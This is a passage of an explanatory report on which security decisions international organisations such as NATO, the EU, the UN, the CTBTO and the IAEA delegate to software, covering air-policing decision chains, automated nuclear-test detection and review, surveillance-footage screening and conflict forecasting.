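# Which security and strategic decisions international organisations can delegate to machines, and which need human judgement

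## How international bodies make security decisions, and where machines enter

International organisations such as the European Union, NATO and the United Nations make security decisions for their member states. They impose sanctions, send missions, guard airspace and verify treaties. Software now does part of this work. It picks signals out of sensor data, screens travellers, forecasts conflict and recommends responses. How much more the organisations could delegate to machines depends on how good the software is, who holds the authority to decide, and on what terms they hold it.

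Strictly, a supranational body is one whose decisions bind its member states, and the EU is the usual example. The word is also used loosely for NATO, the UN and the agencies that verify treaties, although their powers differ a good deal. Delegation means handing a decision, or a step in it, to someone or something else.

### Who can bind whom

Most EU law can pass without every government's consent. According to the Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?*, national ministers in the Council settle about 80% of its legislative work by qualified majority. This requires the support of at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A government that loses such a vote must still apply the law, and the Court of Justice of the EU can rule against it if it refuses. The EU used this ordinary lawmaking process to make its rules for ETIAS, the automated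 system for screening visa-free travellers.

Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, member governments decide foreign and security policy unanimously and cannot legislate on it. Article 4 leaves national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state. An abstention does not block a decision. A government can also attach a formal declaration to its abstention, which is called constructive abstention. It then need not apply the decision, but accepts that the decision commits the Union. If the states that do this make up at least a third of the members and have at least a third of the Union's population, the decision is not adopted.

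Majority voting is allowed in limited areas of foreign policy, for instance when ministers implement an earlier decision or appoint a special representative. It never applies to decisions with military or defence implications. Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) reported that Germany, France, Spain and eight other countries pushed in September 2026 to explore wider use of majority voting. In their letter, which Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* quotes, they also ask for more constructive abstention. Adding areas to the treaty's list of exceptions would require a unanimous decision by national leaders, and the military exclusion would still apply.

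*Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*, from the EU's other main treaty, keeps judges out of foreign and security policy, with a few exceptions. The most important is sanctions on particular people and companies. A judgment of September 2024 shifted the limits on review somewhat. Relatives of people who died or disappeared in Kosovo in 1999 had sued over the work of an EU mission there. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Common foreign and security policy (CFSP)* (2024) explains that judges may review acts with no direct link to "political or strategic choices", such as the mission's choice of staff or its failure to give a complaints panel enforcement powers. They still cannot review the resources that governments gave the mission. Under this distinction, a mission's choice of analytical software seems to be day-to-day management, which judges can review, but the case did not raise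 the point.

NATO decides by consensus, without votes. It says consensus has been its sole basis for decisions since 1949, both in the North Atlantic Council, where all 32 allies sit, and in every committee below it. Michel (2024), in a paper for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, explains that most of the bargaining happens before a proposal reaches the Council. Under the silence procedure, an official may then circulate the text with a deadline, and the text stands if no ally objects in writing by then. The Secretary General can try to persuade governments but cannot overrule any of them.

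Michel calls NATO an alliance of sovereign countries "rather than a supranational body". The difference is clearest when an ally joins a consensus to approve an operation, because it still need not take part. Greece let the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo go ahead despite opposition from almost its entire public, but stayed out of the combat missions.

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, but under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter every UN member agrees to carry out its decisions, including the large majority without a seat. This gives the Council the widest legal reach of these bodies. Any decision beyond procedure needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member that dislikes a text but doesn't want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*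 notes, and the text can still pass. The treaty agencies have only the powers that their own treaties grant, often little more than gathering evidence for states to judge.

### The decision chain, with an unidentified aircraft

Votes and vetoes happen at the top of these organisations, but most of the work happens lower down, in a chain of steps from data to action: collect, detect, assess, recommend, decide and act. NATO's air policing, the permanent peacetime watch over allied airspace, is one example.

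Suppose an aircraft approaches allied airspace with its transponder off. Radars *collect* returns from everything in the sky. A person or program *detects* that one track is abnormal. Typical signs are a missing transponder signal and radio silence, according to a description of interceptions on the US 106th Rescue Wing's website. Staff *assess* what the aircraft might be, and often it is a civilian or military plane with a malfunction. They *recommend* a response. The commander of a Combined Air Operations Centre, the NATO headquarters for that region's airspace, *decides* whether to launch fighters. Then the pilots *act*. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the jets take off within minutes, and a control centre on the ground guides them to the aircraft so that the pilots can identify it by eye.

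When software is added to this chain, a human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until a person approves. For example, the software might flag the track and propose an interception, but no jet moves until the commander says yes. A human is "on the loop" if the system acts on its own but a person can stop it. For example, a battery of small interceptor drones might launch by itself against any track that meets certain criteria, while an officer watches a screen and can call the drones back if there are enough seconds left to notice and react.

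Both labels describe single steps better than whole systems. An air defence network might discard thousands of harmless tracks without human supervision but still need a commander's approval before any launch.

Making a decision is also different from supporting one. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, apply this distinction to governments considering whether to go to war. In what they call automated self-defence, a machine's own response to an attack or an encounter could start the fighting. A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends, and people remain "the final arbiters". Maven, the data-analysis software in NATO's allied headquarters, is a decision-support system in this sense.

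The distinction is clear on paper but quickly becomes less clear in the aircraft example. The commander holds the formal power, but if the software never flags the track, the commander has nothing to decide. If the software labels the track as probably hostile, the commander starts from that label and may check it too little, a habit known as automation bias. A program with no authority can therefore determine the outcome, and its influence is hardest to notice when it leaves something out.

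AI is further from replacing the council at the top. *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro, 2021) reports that participants in a 2020 NATO conference thought AI was unlikely to take decisions for the North Atlantic Council any time soon. One reason they gave was that political judgement is hard to turn into data and parameters. That reason has weakened, since language models now work directly with diplomatic prose. A plainer obstacle remains because a NATO decision consists of the consent of 32 governments, which software cannot give.

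### Three delegations

By the time a program sorts the aircraft's track, authority has already changed hands twice.

States first delegate to an organisation, most openly in the UN Charter, where members "confer" on the Security Council the main responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The organisation then delegates to an official or a committee. At NATO, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the alliance's top military officer, has overall responsibility for air defence. NATO says round-the-clock control runs through Allied Air Command at Ramstein in Germany and three Combined Air Operations Centres. EU ministers can likewise authorise their Political and Security Committee to direct a crisis operation while it lasts. Finally, the official delegates to a machine, as when an operations centre lets software decide which tracks its staff should examine.

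How much authority the organisation should pass to its officials is still unsettled. In June 2026, European Pravda (2026) reported that allies wanted to give the Supreme Allied Commander more freedom to shoot down drones, and wanted the change in place before their leaders met in Ankara the following month.

Each delegation builds on the one before it. Suppose the allies agree that commanders may intercept aircraft that pose a threat. A staff officer turns this into a working rule that covers any aircraft that has no transponder signal, doesn't answer the radio and is heading towards the border. A programmer then puts numbers on the rule, such as ninety seconds of silence and a distance of thirty kilometres. Each step is reasonable but adds a choice that nobody higher up made. When the software flags an airliner with a broken radio after ninety-one seconds, it does so on the authority of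 32 governments that don't know about the ninety-second limit.

Taking authority back can be harder than giving it. If the allies grant a standing permission by consensus, they also need consensus to change it for the whole alliance. A government that no longer trusts the software can withhold its own aircraft, but it cannot switch the system off for everyone else. Similarly, one permanent member of the Security Council can veto the repeal of an open-ended mandate. The EU avoids this problem because the authority it gives its committee ends with the operation.

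### Many governments in one chain

In Britain, one government controls the whole air defence process under one body of law. Forces News describes a surveillance team at RAF Boulmer that builds an air picture from radar sites, civilian air traffic information and intelligence. The team shares this picture with a national operations centre at High Wycombe, which decides whether to scramble jets, and Boulmer passes the order to the pilots.

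An alliance has to assemble its decision chain from parts that belong to different owners, starting with data. Lucarelli and colleagues' volume records that allies have different policies on privacy, sharing and sovereignty, and that these differences limit the data available to the alliance. Shared software can use only the data each government chooses to release, so its output can be more complete for one country than for another, and an official reading it may not know where the gaps are.

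Members also keep their own legal limits. According to Michel, for operations outside NATO territory that do not fall under collective defence, German law requires a simple parliamentary majority before troops deploy, and Hungarian law requires a two-thirds majority. In Afghanistan, some governments placed restrictions, known as caveats, on where and how NATO commanders could use their forces. Software that ignores such limits will recommend missions that some available units are not allowed to carry out.

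Member states and NATO can each order fighters into the air on the same day, against the same type of aircraft. Defence Industry Europe's *Allied air forces demonstrate sustained NATO air policing across eastern flank* reports that on 22 January 2026 Swedish and Finnish fighters took off on national orders in response to Russian aircraft near NATO airspace, while the NATO centre at Uedem in Germany scrambled Italian fighters.

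Members must also agree before they act together. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NATO invoked its collective defence clause within 24 hours. But in February 2003, when Türkiye felt threatened by Iraq and asked the alliance to plan for its defence, France, Germany and Belgium objected. The stand-off lasted days, until Germany and Belgium agreed to move the request to a committee in which France did not sit. Edgar Buckley and Kurt Volker, two NATO experts whom Michel quotes, wrote in 2010 that the alliance's reputation for slowness and weak performance came mainly from political disagreement and under-investment, and less from inefficient procedure. If they are right, faster software will do little to make the alliance quicker or more effective.

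### Too much data and too little time

Two pressures nonetheless push these bodies towards automation, and the first is volume. NATO (2021) put traffic in European airspace at about 35,000 movements a day, with some 40 radar stations on duty around the clock. Its jets flew about 400 interception missions in 2020. The figures come from different years, but together they suggest roughly one interception for every 30,000 movements. Nearly all the work is deciding what to ignore. Lucarelli and colleagues add that the data arrives fast, from sources that vary in reliability, and that overload can hide the signals decision-makers need. Volume therefore leads these bodies to use machines in the early steps of the chain, where people cannot look at everything.

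Shortage of time creates pressure to use machines in the later steps of a decision. Justin Bronk's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron* (RUSI, September 2026) describes a steady increase over 18 months in drones entering allied airspace, most of them Russian and a few of them stray Ukrainian ones. Political bodies act more slowly. The EU's foreign policy chief can call an extraordinary meeting of ministers within 48 hours, or sooner in an emergency. The North Atlantic Council met on the morning of 12 August 2026 to discuss airspace violations in Poland and Romania that had already happened (NATO, 2026).

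An intruding aircraft may have to be dealt with in minutes, which is too little time for a council to meet. The usual solution is pre-delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to act when stated conditions are met, without a new decision by the body that gave it. *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (Großwald, 2026) describes a national version used on 17 September 2026. Poland's operational commander authorised F-16 pilots to shoot down a fast-moving object if it crossed the border, but it came down four kilometres short. A pilot would still have fired the missile, but a computer can check sooner than a pilot whether an object has crossed a border. Once permission depends on a check like that, letting the computer act on it is a small further change.

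## Detecting nuclear tests: automatic lists, human analysts and the verdict of states

Detecting nuclear tests can take longer than air defence, where a commander may have minutes to act, because the explosion is already over when anyone notices it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna does this work for 187 states. Its computers produce a first account of the event within about an hour, its analysts correct that account over several days, and governments then judge whether the event was a nuclear test.

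The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and opened for signature in 1996. It is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first, and several, including the United States, China and North Korea, have not. The monitoring runs provisionally in the meantime. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation had certified 293 of 321 planned stations by the end of 2025. More than half are seismic stations, which record ground movements. The others detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air (infrasound), or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

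### From an explosion to an event list

At 00:54 GMT on 25 May 2009, North Korea exploded a nuclear device underground at its test site in the country's north-east. Seismic waves from that site take about a minute to reach the primary station at Wonju in South Korea and about ten minutes to reach the one at Warramunga in northern Australia. Both stations send data to Vienna continuously.

A program first examines each station's data separately. It compares the signal's average strength over a short window with its average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio of the two rises sharply. It also measures the signal's arrival time, size, direction of origin and "slowness", which is the inverse of the wave's apparent speed across the station and gives a rough idea of the distance travelled.

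Other programs then work out which detections at different stations came from the same event. This is hard because there are typically more than 100 earthquakes a day, according to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. States receive the results as three Standard Event Lists (SEL1, SEL2 and SEL3), followed by two further bulletins.

| Product | Produced by | Time after the event | What it adds |
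|---|---|---|---|
| SEL1 | Programs | 1 hour | Primary seismic stations and ocean sound |
| SEL2 | Programs | 4 hours | Auxiliary seismic stations and infrasound |
| SEL3 | Programs | 6 hours | Data that arrived late |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Analysts | 4 to 6 days | Deletions, corrections and missed events |
| Standard Screened Event Bulletin | Programs | After the review | Removal of events that look natural |

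The times for the automatic lists come from CTBTO's current overview. The time for the reviewed bulletin comes from CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*, a page from 2008, when the automatic lists still took two, six and twelve hours.

In 2009 the first information reached governments at 02:24 GMT, ninety minutes after the explosion. It gave the event's location, magnitude, depth and time, according to the organisation's statement in Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test*. Updates followed within two and four hours, and a technical briefing took place the same morning.

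No one approves the three automatic lists before they go out. The programs use the first list, SEL1, to choose which auxiliary stations to request more data from, so they may have less data on an event missing from SEL1 when they compile the second list.

### What the analysts change

Analysts at the organisation's International Data Centre review every event in SEL3. They delete events that never happened and add signals that the programs left out. When the programs have merged two events into one or split one into two, the analysts correct the error. They also search for events that the programs missed. Senior analysts check their work.

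Analysts put every event they believe to be real into a working list, the Late Event Bulletin. The Reviewed Event Bulletin contains only the events on that list with enough evidence. At least three primary stations must have recorded the event, and the measurements of time, direction and slowness must together reach a minimum weight.

The CTBTO says the review cuts the number of events by about half, but the long-run totals show a somewhat smaller reduction. In *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, Qorbani, Wang and colleagues count 1,270,000 SEL3 events between June 1999 and May 2023, compared with 945,000 in the Late Event Bulletin and 760,000 in the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

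These totals understate the analysts' work, because additions partly cancel out deletions. Between July 2018 and July 2019, about 56% of SEL3 events had no counterpart in the reviewed bulletin, and about 30% of events in the reviewed bulletin had none in SEL3. So for every 100 automatic events, analysts kept about 44, dropped about 56 and added about 19 that they had found by hand or with search tools. Some of the 56 were real but too small to qualify. The events they kept also changed, because analysts recalculate an event's location when they save it.

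A government that relied on SEL3 alone would therefore have a list in which most entries fail review and almost a third of the events that pass review are missing.

### How detections become an event

Most of these errors arise when the programs group detections. The centre has used a program called Global Association (GA) for this since 2001. GA divides the Earth's surface into grid cells and treats each cell in turn as a possible source. For the cell that contains North Korea's test site, standard travel times predict that a wave will reach Warramunga about nine minutes after it reaches Wonju. If detections at those two stations are about nine minutes apart, and their directions and sizes also fit, GA groups them as a candidate event.

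Neighbouring cells produce candidates that use the same detections, and a long set of rules determines which candidate to keep. The rules have many parameters, which engineers find slow and difficult to tune.

NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis) grew out of a 2009 workshop between the centre and machine learning researchers. It uses the same detections and much of the same physics, but it is Bayesian, meaning it starts with initial estimates and revises them using the evidence. These estimates cover how often earthquakes occur in each place, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size at a given distance, how far measured arrival times usually stray from predictions, and how often each station reports noise. NET-VISA learns most of them from the analysts' past bulletins.

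This lets NET-VISA take account of stations that detected nothing. If a sensitive station near a supposed explosion detected nothing, the explosion is less likely to have happened. GA, by contrast, locates an event using only the detections it has grouped.

NET-VISA begins by treating each detection as the possible first wave of an event. It then moves detections from one event to another, and tries 100 random changes to an event's place, time and size, keeping the best. Each event gets a score based on a ratio:

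$$\frac{P(\text{the event happened and caused these detections})}{P(\text{no event happened and they are noise or echoes})}$$

The program drops events that score too low.

During testing, some objected that the program might reject an explosion in a quiet region, where a test would be most suspicious, because it rates events as more likely where earthquakes have happened before. The designers had allowed for this by giving every place on Earth some chance of an event. They also pointed to North Korea's test of February 2013, which scored 821.5 on the program's logarithmic scale, with its unusual location contributing only −12.7.

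This answers the objection for a test that many stations recorded clearly, but less well for a small or muffled one. In the 2013 data the location term ranged from −4.4 to −23.8, so location alone could change a score by about 19 points, which could matter for an event with only a few faint detections.

### What NET-VISA gains and where it errs

In the same comparison from July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's list contained 86% of the events in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 70% for GA. Its share of false events was only slightly lower, with 53% of its events having no counterpart in the bulletin, compared with 56% for GA.

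Analysts were already using NET-VISA when they compiled the bulletin, so it is not a fully independent standard. A better check used events from 2013 that were listed in an outside catalogue with locations accurate to within five kilometres. NET-VISA found more of these events than GA did, and more than the analysts' bulletin contained.

The program also has particular weaknesses:

- It does worse than GA on events more than 300 km down. Depth matters because nobody can set off a bomb that deep, so an explosion wrongly placed there would look innocent.
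- In one area of the eastern Mediterranean it listed 3,188 events in fifteen months, against GA's 1,478. Analysts confirmed some of the extra events, but the centre's staff could not fully explain the difference.
- Some of its events break the centre's rules on minimum evidence. Enforcing those rules lowered its performance by 5% in a 2021 test.

How many false events to accept in order to avoid missing a real one is a policy choice. When the centre's staff chose how much past data NET-VISA should learn from, they gave a false event one tenth the weight of a missed one. That is sensible for a body looking for secret tests, though it gives analysts more to check. Like the ninety-second limit in the aircraft example, it is a choice that few of the governments relying on the output are likely to know about.

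The centre introduced NET-VISA slowly, running it alongside GA from July 2017. From January 2018, every analyst reviewed GA's list first, then pressed a button to see what else NET-VISA had found. In the 1,200 days that followed, the Late Event Bulletin had 4.6% more events than in the 1,200 days before, or about seven more a day.

CTBTO reports that in 2025 Working Group B, where member states' experts oversee verification, agreed that NET-VISA's list should replace GA's as the analysts' starting point. States thus approved the change of algorithm themselves, sixteen years after the workshop.

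The new arrangement could weaken a safeguard against NET-VISA learning from its own mistakes. While analysts started from GA's list, their bulletin gave NET-VISA partly independent training data. Once they start from NET-VISA's own list, any mistake they miss can return as training data. The approved version should slow this effect, but not remove it, because it uses long-term estimates, whereas the earlier version relearned many of its estimates each week from the latest 60 days. Periodic reviews of raw data by analysts who have not seen the program's list would help to measure the effect.

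*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Russell, 2017) describes SIGVISA, which infers events directly from the recorded waves without relying on a separate detection program. Five events at North Korea's test site left very similar traces at one station, so a new signal can be matched against old ones. The centre is preparing software that uses such matching for expert analyses that states request.

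### From "explosion" to "nuclear test"

The reviewed bulletin establishes that an event happened and where. Another program then screens out events that look natural. An earthquake usually produces small P-waves, which arrive first, and large S-waves, which arrive later, while an explosion usually does the reverse. CTBTO illustrates this with recordings from South Korea. North Korea's first test, in 2006, shows much larger P-waves than S-waves, and a 2002 earthquake in the same region shows the opposite. The program also uses the event's depth and compares waves that travelled through the Earth with waves that travelled along its surface.

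Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect screening to clear 32% of the events in the reviewed bulletin. Another 35% are too small for the program to consider, and 19% come with too little data. The remaining 14% are tested but not cleared. At the long-run average of about 87 reviewed events a day, that is roughly twelve a day. Nearly all of these are not nuclear tests, so an organisation that treated them all as suspect would make false accusations every day.

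Seismic waves also cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough conventional explosion would produce similar waves. Radioactivity can, but it may take up to two weeks to drift to a station and another two or three days to collect and measure. The stations detected no radioactivity that could be linked to the 2009 test, but they did detect some that could be linked to the 2013 test. The organisation says in Scoop's *CTBTO on the unusual seismic event detected in DRPK* that no other body detected any from that test.

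That statement calls a later North Korean explosion an "unusual seismic event". The 2009 statement refers to a test that North Korea had "announced" or "declared". In both cases the organisation reports its measurements and leaves governments to say whether the explosion was nuclear.

The treaty's Protocol requires this division, because its rules for the data centre leave the final judgement on the nature of any event to the member states. States also control the screening rules. The criteria go into an operational manual, and the first conference of member states must approve the manual's initial version (CTBTO, 2023).

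The reason is political. Saying that a country has tested a bomb means accusing it of breaking a treaty, and sanctions may follow. Few governments would let an international secretariat make that accusation on their behalf or against them. The larger powers also have satellite data and intelligence that they will not share with the organisation, and they want to weigh these alongside the seismic data. The organisation also has reason to stay out of the dispute, because its stations and laboratories are on the territory of 89 countries, including some that it might one day have to accuse.

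In 2009 the judgement was easy, because North Korea had announced the test. The UN Security Council condemned it and tightened sanctions on 12 June, less than three weeks later. Judgement would be much harder if the state denied testing. Floyd (2025), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, maintains that the system "can and will" detect any nuclear test explosion anywhere, and notes that it has detected all six declared tests this century. But that record cannot show how well the system would detect a test that a state tried to hide.

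A state can try to hide a nuclear test by "decoupling" it, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports a US experiment meant to make such tests easier to detect, amid allegations that China is conducting them in secret. Better software might find a fainter signal, but governments would still argue over what it meant.

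The CTBTO says in Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025) that final confirmation of a nuclear test must come from what inspectors find on the ground. Inspectors cannot go until the treaty is in force, and even then 30 of the 51 states on its Executive Council would have to vote for each inspection.

The drawback of leaving the verdict to states is that many cannot judge the evidence for themselves. Every signatory may see all the data, but a government without seismologists can make little use of it. Since 2022, CTBTO has been working to change this and has helped 17 countries set up or revive a national data centre. States that still cannot analyse the data depend on the International Data Centre's bulletins or on what an ally tells them.

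Mistakes in this system are easy to reverse. If SEL1 contains a false event, an analyst can delete it within days, and the raw data remain available to anyone who doubts the result. No weapon fires automatically, unlike in the nuclear command systems that UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 is concerned with. A missed event is more serious because people may not think to look for it.

### Cameras in nuclear plants

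The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Much of its evidence is video from surveillance cameras. It had more than 1,300 of them at nuclear facilities in 2021, and most of what they record is of no interest.

Machine learning already helps with the review. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built a tool for Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, which inspects many of the same sites. The centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can cut the number of events needing close review over six months from 700 to 11. Euratom is now introducing the tool across the EU.

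*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026), a paper with IAEA co-authors, describes how inspectors can train software on surveillance images. They label a few images from one camera, and the software trains a small model for that camera and the area they care about, then picks out more images for them to label. A separate model for each camera makes sense because a fuel cask in one plant may look nothing like a cask in another.

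The reduction from 700 to 11 measures the time saved. The developers also say the tool still detects everything that matters, which is more important and harder to prove. A CTBTO analyst reads the whole automatic list and also looks for events it missed, whereas an inspector who looks closely at 11 events largely trusts the software about the other 689. Regularly checking a random sample of those would show whether the trust is justified.

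The IAEA sets the limit on machines later in the process. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a workshop held in January 2025, lists footage review among the tasks where AI already saves effort, but says that AI cannot replace inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The report's argument that AI does not reason has become less convincing, but its insistence on human control of the conclusions is more persuasive, because a country accused of hiding material will want to question whoever reached the finding.

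IAEA staff also go further than their counterparts at the CTBTO. Inspectors report what they saw and measured, and each year the secretariat states whether it can conclude that a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, decides whether to formally find that a country has broken its obligations, and can report the country to the Security Council. In June 2025 the Board's members had the same inspection reports but split over Iran, finding it in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

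## Forecasting conflict for the UN, the EU and the African Union

Conflict forecasters estimate how many people will die in fighting in future months, whereas nuclear monitors look for events that have already happened. Nobody can check a forecast until the months it covers have passed. Forecasters have also automated more of their analysis than nuclear monitors have. Software turns raw data into a forecast for every country, every month, and UN agencies and governments read the results. People still decide how to respond, and they often take no action.

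### What VIEWS predicts

The main public system is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS, originally ViEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run together. *ViEWS* (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim of making it transparent, public and uniform in coverage. Each month it forecasts conflict deaths up to three years ahead for countries worldwide and, in Africa and the Middle East, also for grid cells about 55 km on each side at the equator.

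PRIO's central estimates for 2026 were 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine and 4,300 in Sudan. All three were well below the 2025 counts, which were 59,600, about 14,000 and about 7,200 when PRIO published the forecast. The estimates take into account the chance that a war ends, and PRIO says its forecasts tend to "err on the conservative side". The estimate for Sudan had more than doubled in a month.

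The most important input is the record of past violence. Lindqvist-McGowan, von der Maase and Timlick (2025), who work on VIEWS, say its core models rely heavily on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and ACLED, two projects that record individual violent events. The models also use data on the economy, climate, geography and political institutions.

VIEWS combines many sub-models, each with its own data and algorithm. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, describe a model of this general kind, which they entered in a VIEWS competition. To forecast deaths in one grid cell in December 2018 from data that ends in October 2017, it works as follows:

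1. It learns from past cases by pairing conditions in one month with deaths 14 months later. The most recent usable pair is August 2016 and October 2017.
2. One program estimates the chance that anyone will die in the cell that month.
3. Another program, which learns only from cells and months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if there were violence.
4. The model combines the two into 1,000 possible outcomes. If the chance of violence is 5%, then 50 outcomes come from the third step and the other 950 are zero.

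The result is a spread of possible outcomes, which is more useful than a single number. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a place with a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. The average, 1.2 deaths, looks harmless and hides the small chance of 120 deaths, which a planner needs to know about.

### Scoring a forecast

Most of the time, nobody dies. Hegre and colleagues count zero deaths in 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-cell months, so a program that always predicts peace is nearly always right. The competition therefore used a measure that takes the whole spread into account, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

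$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbb{1}(x \ge y)\big)^2 \, dx$$

Here *F(x)* is the forecast probability of *x* deaths or fewer, and *y* is the number of people who died. The second term is 0 when *x* is below *y* and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The score for a single-number forecast is the size of its error.

In the example above, the forecast scores 120 × 0.01² = 0.012 if nobody dies and 120 × 0.99² ≈ 117.6 if 120 people do. A forecast of certain peace would score 0 and 120 respectively. If the 1% probability is exactly right, the first forecast averages 1.188 over many such months and the second averages 1.2, so the warning improves the score by just 1%. A small improvement in the score can therefore matter more than it appears to. Mittermaier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating forecasts of varying accuracy.

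A score also needs something to compare it with. In an earlier VIEWS competition, teams had to predict the change in deaths, and Hegre and colleagues report that most of the teams' models scored worse than a baseline that always predicted no change. Mittermaier and colleagues' later model did better, based on its grid-cell scores.

| Year | Their model | Same as last known month | Always zero | Past year, with neighbouring cells |
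|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.386 | 0.144 | 0.147 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.144 | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.123 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.970 | 0.940 | 0.928 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.457 | 1.138 | 1.131 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 9.750 | 0.224 | 0.250 |

The model beats the baselines every year, but its lead over "always zero" ranges from about 12% in 2019 to 1% in 2022. Scores are worse in 2021 and 2022 mainly because far more people died. The no-change baseline scored very badly in 2023, most likely because it copied October 2022, the month just before a ceasefire in Ethiopia's Tigray war.

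A benchmark based on a year of past data is harder to beat than one based on a single month. The competition also had a live round, with forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. In February 2025, PRIO reported that a benchmark called Conflictology, which reuses recent death counts as the forecast, was ahead of every team for both countries and grid cells. Mittermaier and colleagues finished first among the grid-cell entries. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) has since reported a neural network substantially more accurate than the official VIEWS baseline, especially for grid cells.

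### Why new wars are harder to predict

These models get most of their accuracy from data on past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) compares versions of an earlier VIEWS model by average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a model ranks the places that turn violent above those that don't. The basic version scored 0.049. Adding conflict history raised the score to 0.225, and the full system reached only 0.277. The model therefore lacks its best evidence in places with no recent violence.

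The remaining inputs mostly change slowly. A country can be poor and badly governed for decades without a war, so these conditions help forecasters judge where a war might start but are little help in judging when. Iacus and colleagues found that slow-moving factors add little to short-range forecasts if the model already includes recent events. New outbreaks are also rare, so models have few examples to learn from, and countries with similar problems often have very different outcomes.

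Some of this may be bad luck that no model could foresee. But Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that some of it comes from missing data, for example about what armed groups and governments intend. One team in the VIEWS competition tried to make up for missing data with topics drawn from more than six million newspaper articles. News coverage is also incomplete, however, because reporters cannot reach every place where people are being killed.

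Models can both miss deadly violence and overpredict it. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the outcomes that Mittermaier and colleagues' model produced were zero, but a significant number of people died there. On the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells, but only 7 of those cells had that many. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares that forecast to a blurred copy of the previous year's map.

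PRIO points out that VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024. But large wars often last for years, so the previous year's list might have been about as accurate. Officials already know where the current wars are, and would gain most from forecasts of new wars.

### The UN: recording more than forecasting

Parts of the UN Secretariat publish VIEWS forecasts. ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, publishes a version giving the monthly risk of at least 25 deaths in each country. ESCWA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* suggests using it alongside the assessments that UN staff already write. The UN's humanitarian office hosts the VIEWS data, which more than 2,300 users downloaded in 2025, according to PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026).

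Peace operations use software mainly to record what has happened. *Predictive peacekeeping*, a paper from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), describes SAGE, a database in which a mission's soldiers, police and civilian staff log incidents. The mission's Joint Operations Centre manages the data, and analysts search it for trends. SAGE is now part of Unite Aware, a platform that also includes maps, live dashboards and an app for planning patrols.

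The International Peace Institute (IPI), a think tank, found that the UN often introduces such tools before deciding how they will help to protect civilians. As a result, mission staff use them for this purpose in an "ad hoc manner" (IPI, 2023).

ZIF, a German centre for peace operations, has published a proposal to go further and use machine learning to forecast violence from SAGE data. Commanders would move peacekeepers according to the forecasts. One danger is that they could keep sending patrols to the same places, because a mission records most incidents where it already patrols. NET-VISA could similarly learn to repeat its own mistakes.

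### The EU: a ranking, then a choice

The EU has built forecasting into a regular procedure that begins with the Global Conflict Risk Index, a statistical model from the Joint Research Centre. The index covers 140 countries over the next four years. The Centre's *About GCRI* explains that the index multiplies the probability of conflict by its likely intensity. Its 22 variables cover areas including politics, security and demographics.

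*The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024) describes how the EU uses the index to choose priority countries. The index ranks countries already at war, such as Yemen, highest, which is of little use to anyone trying to prevent a war. It also misses recent events and was designed around civil wars, so it is poorly suited to a case like Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Regional experts and intelligence staff therefore add their own assessments. Senior managers from the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service then receive a list of 20 countries and choose 10 as priorities, taking into account the EU's interests, its influence in each country and what others are doing. They inform the member states through the Political and Security Committee.

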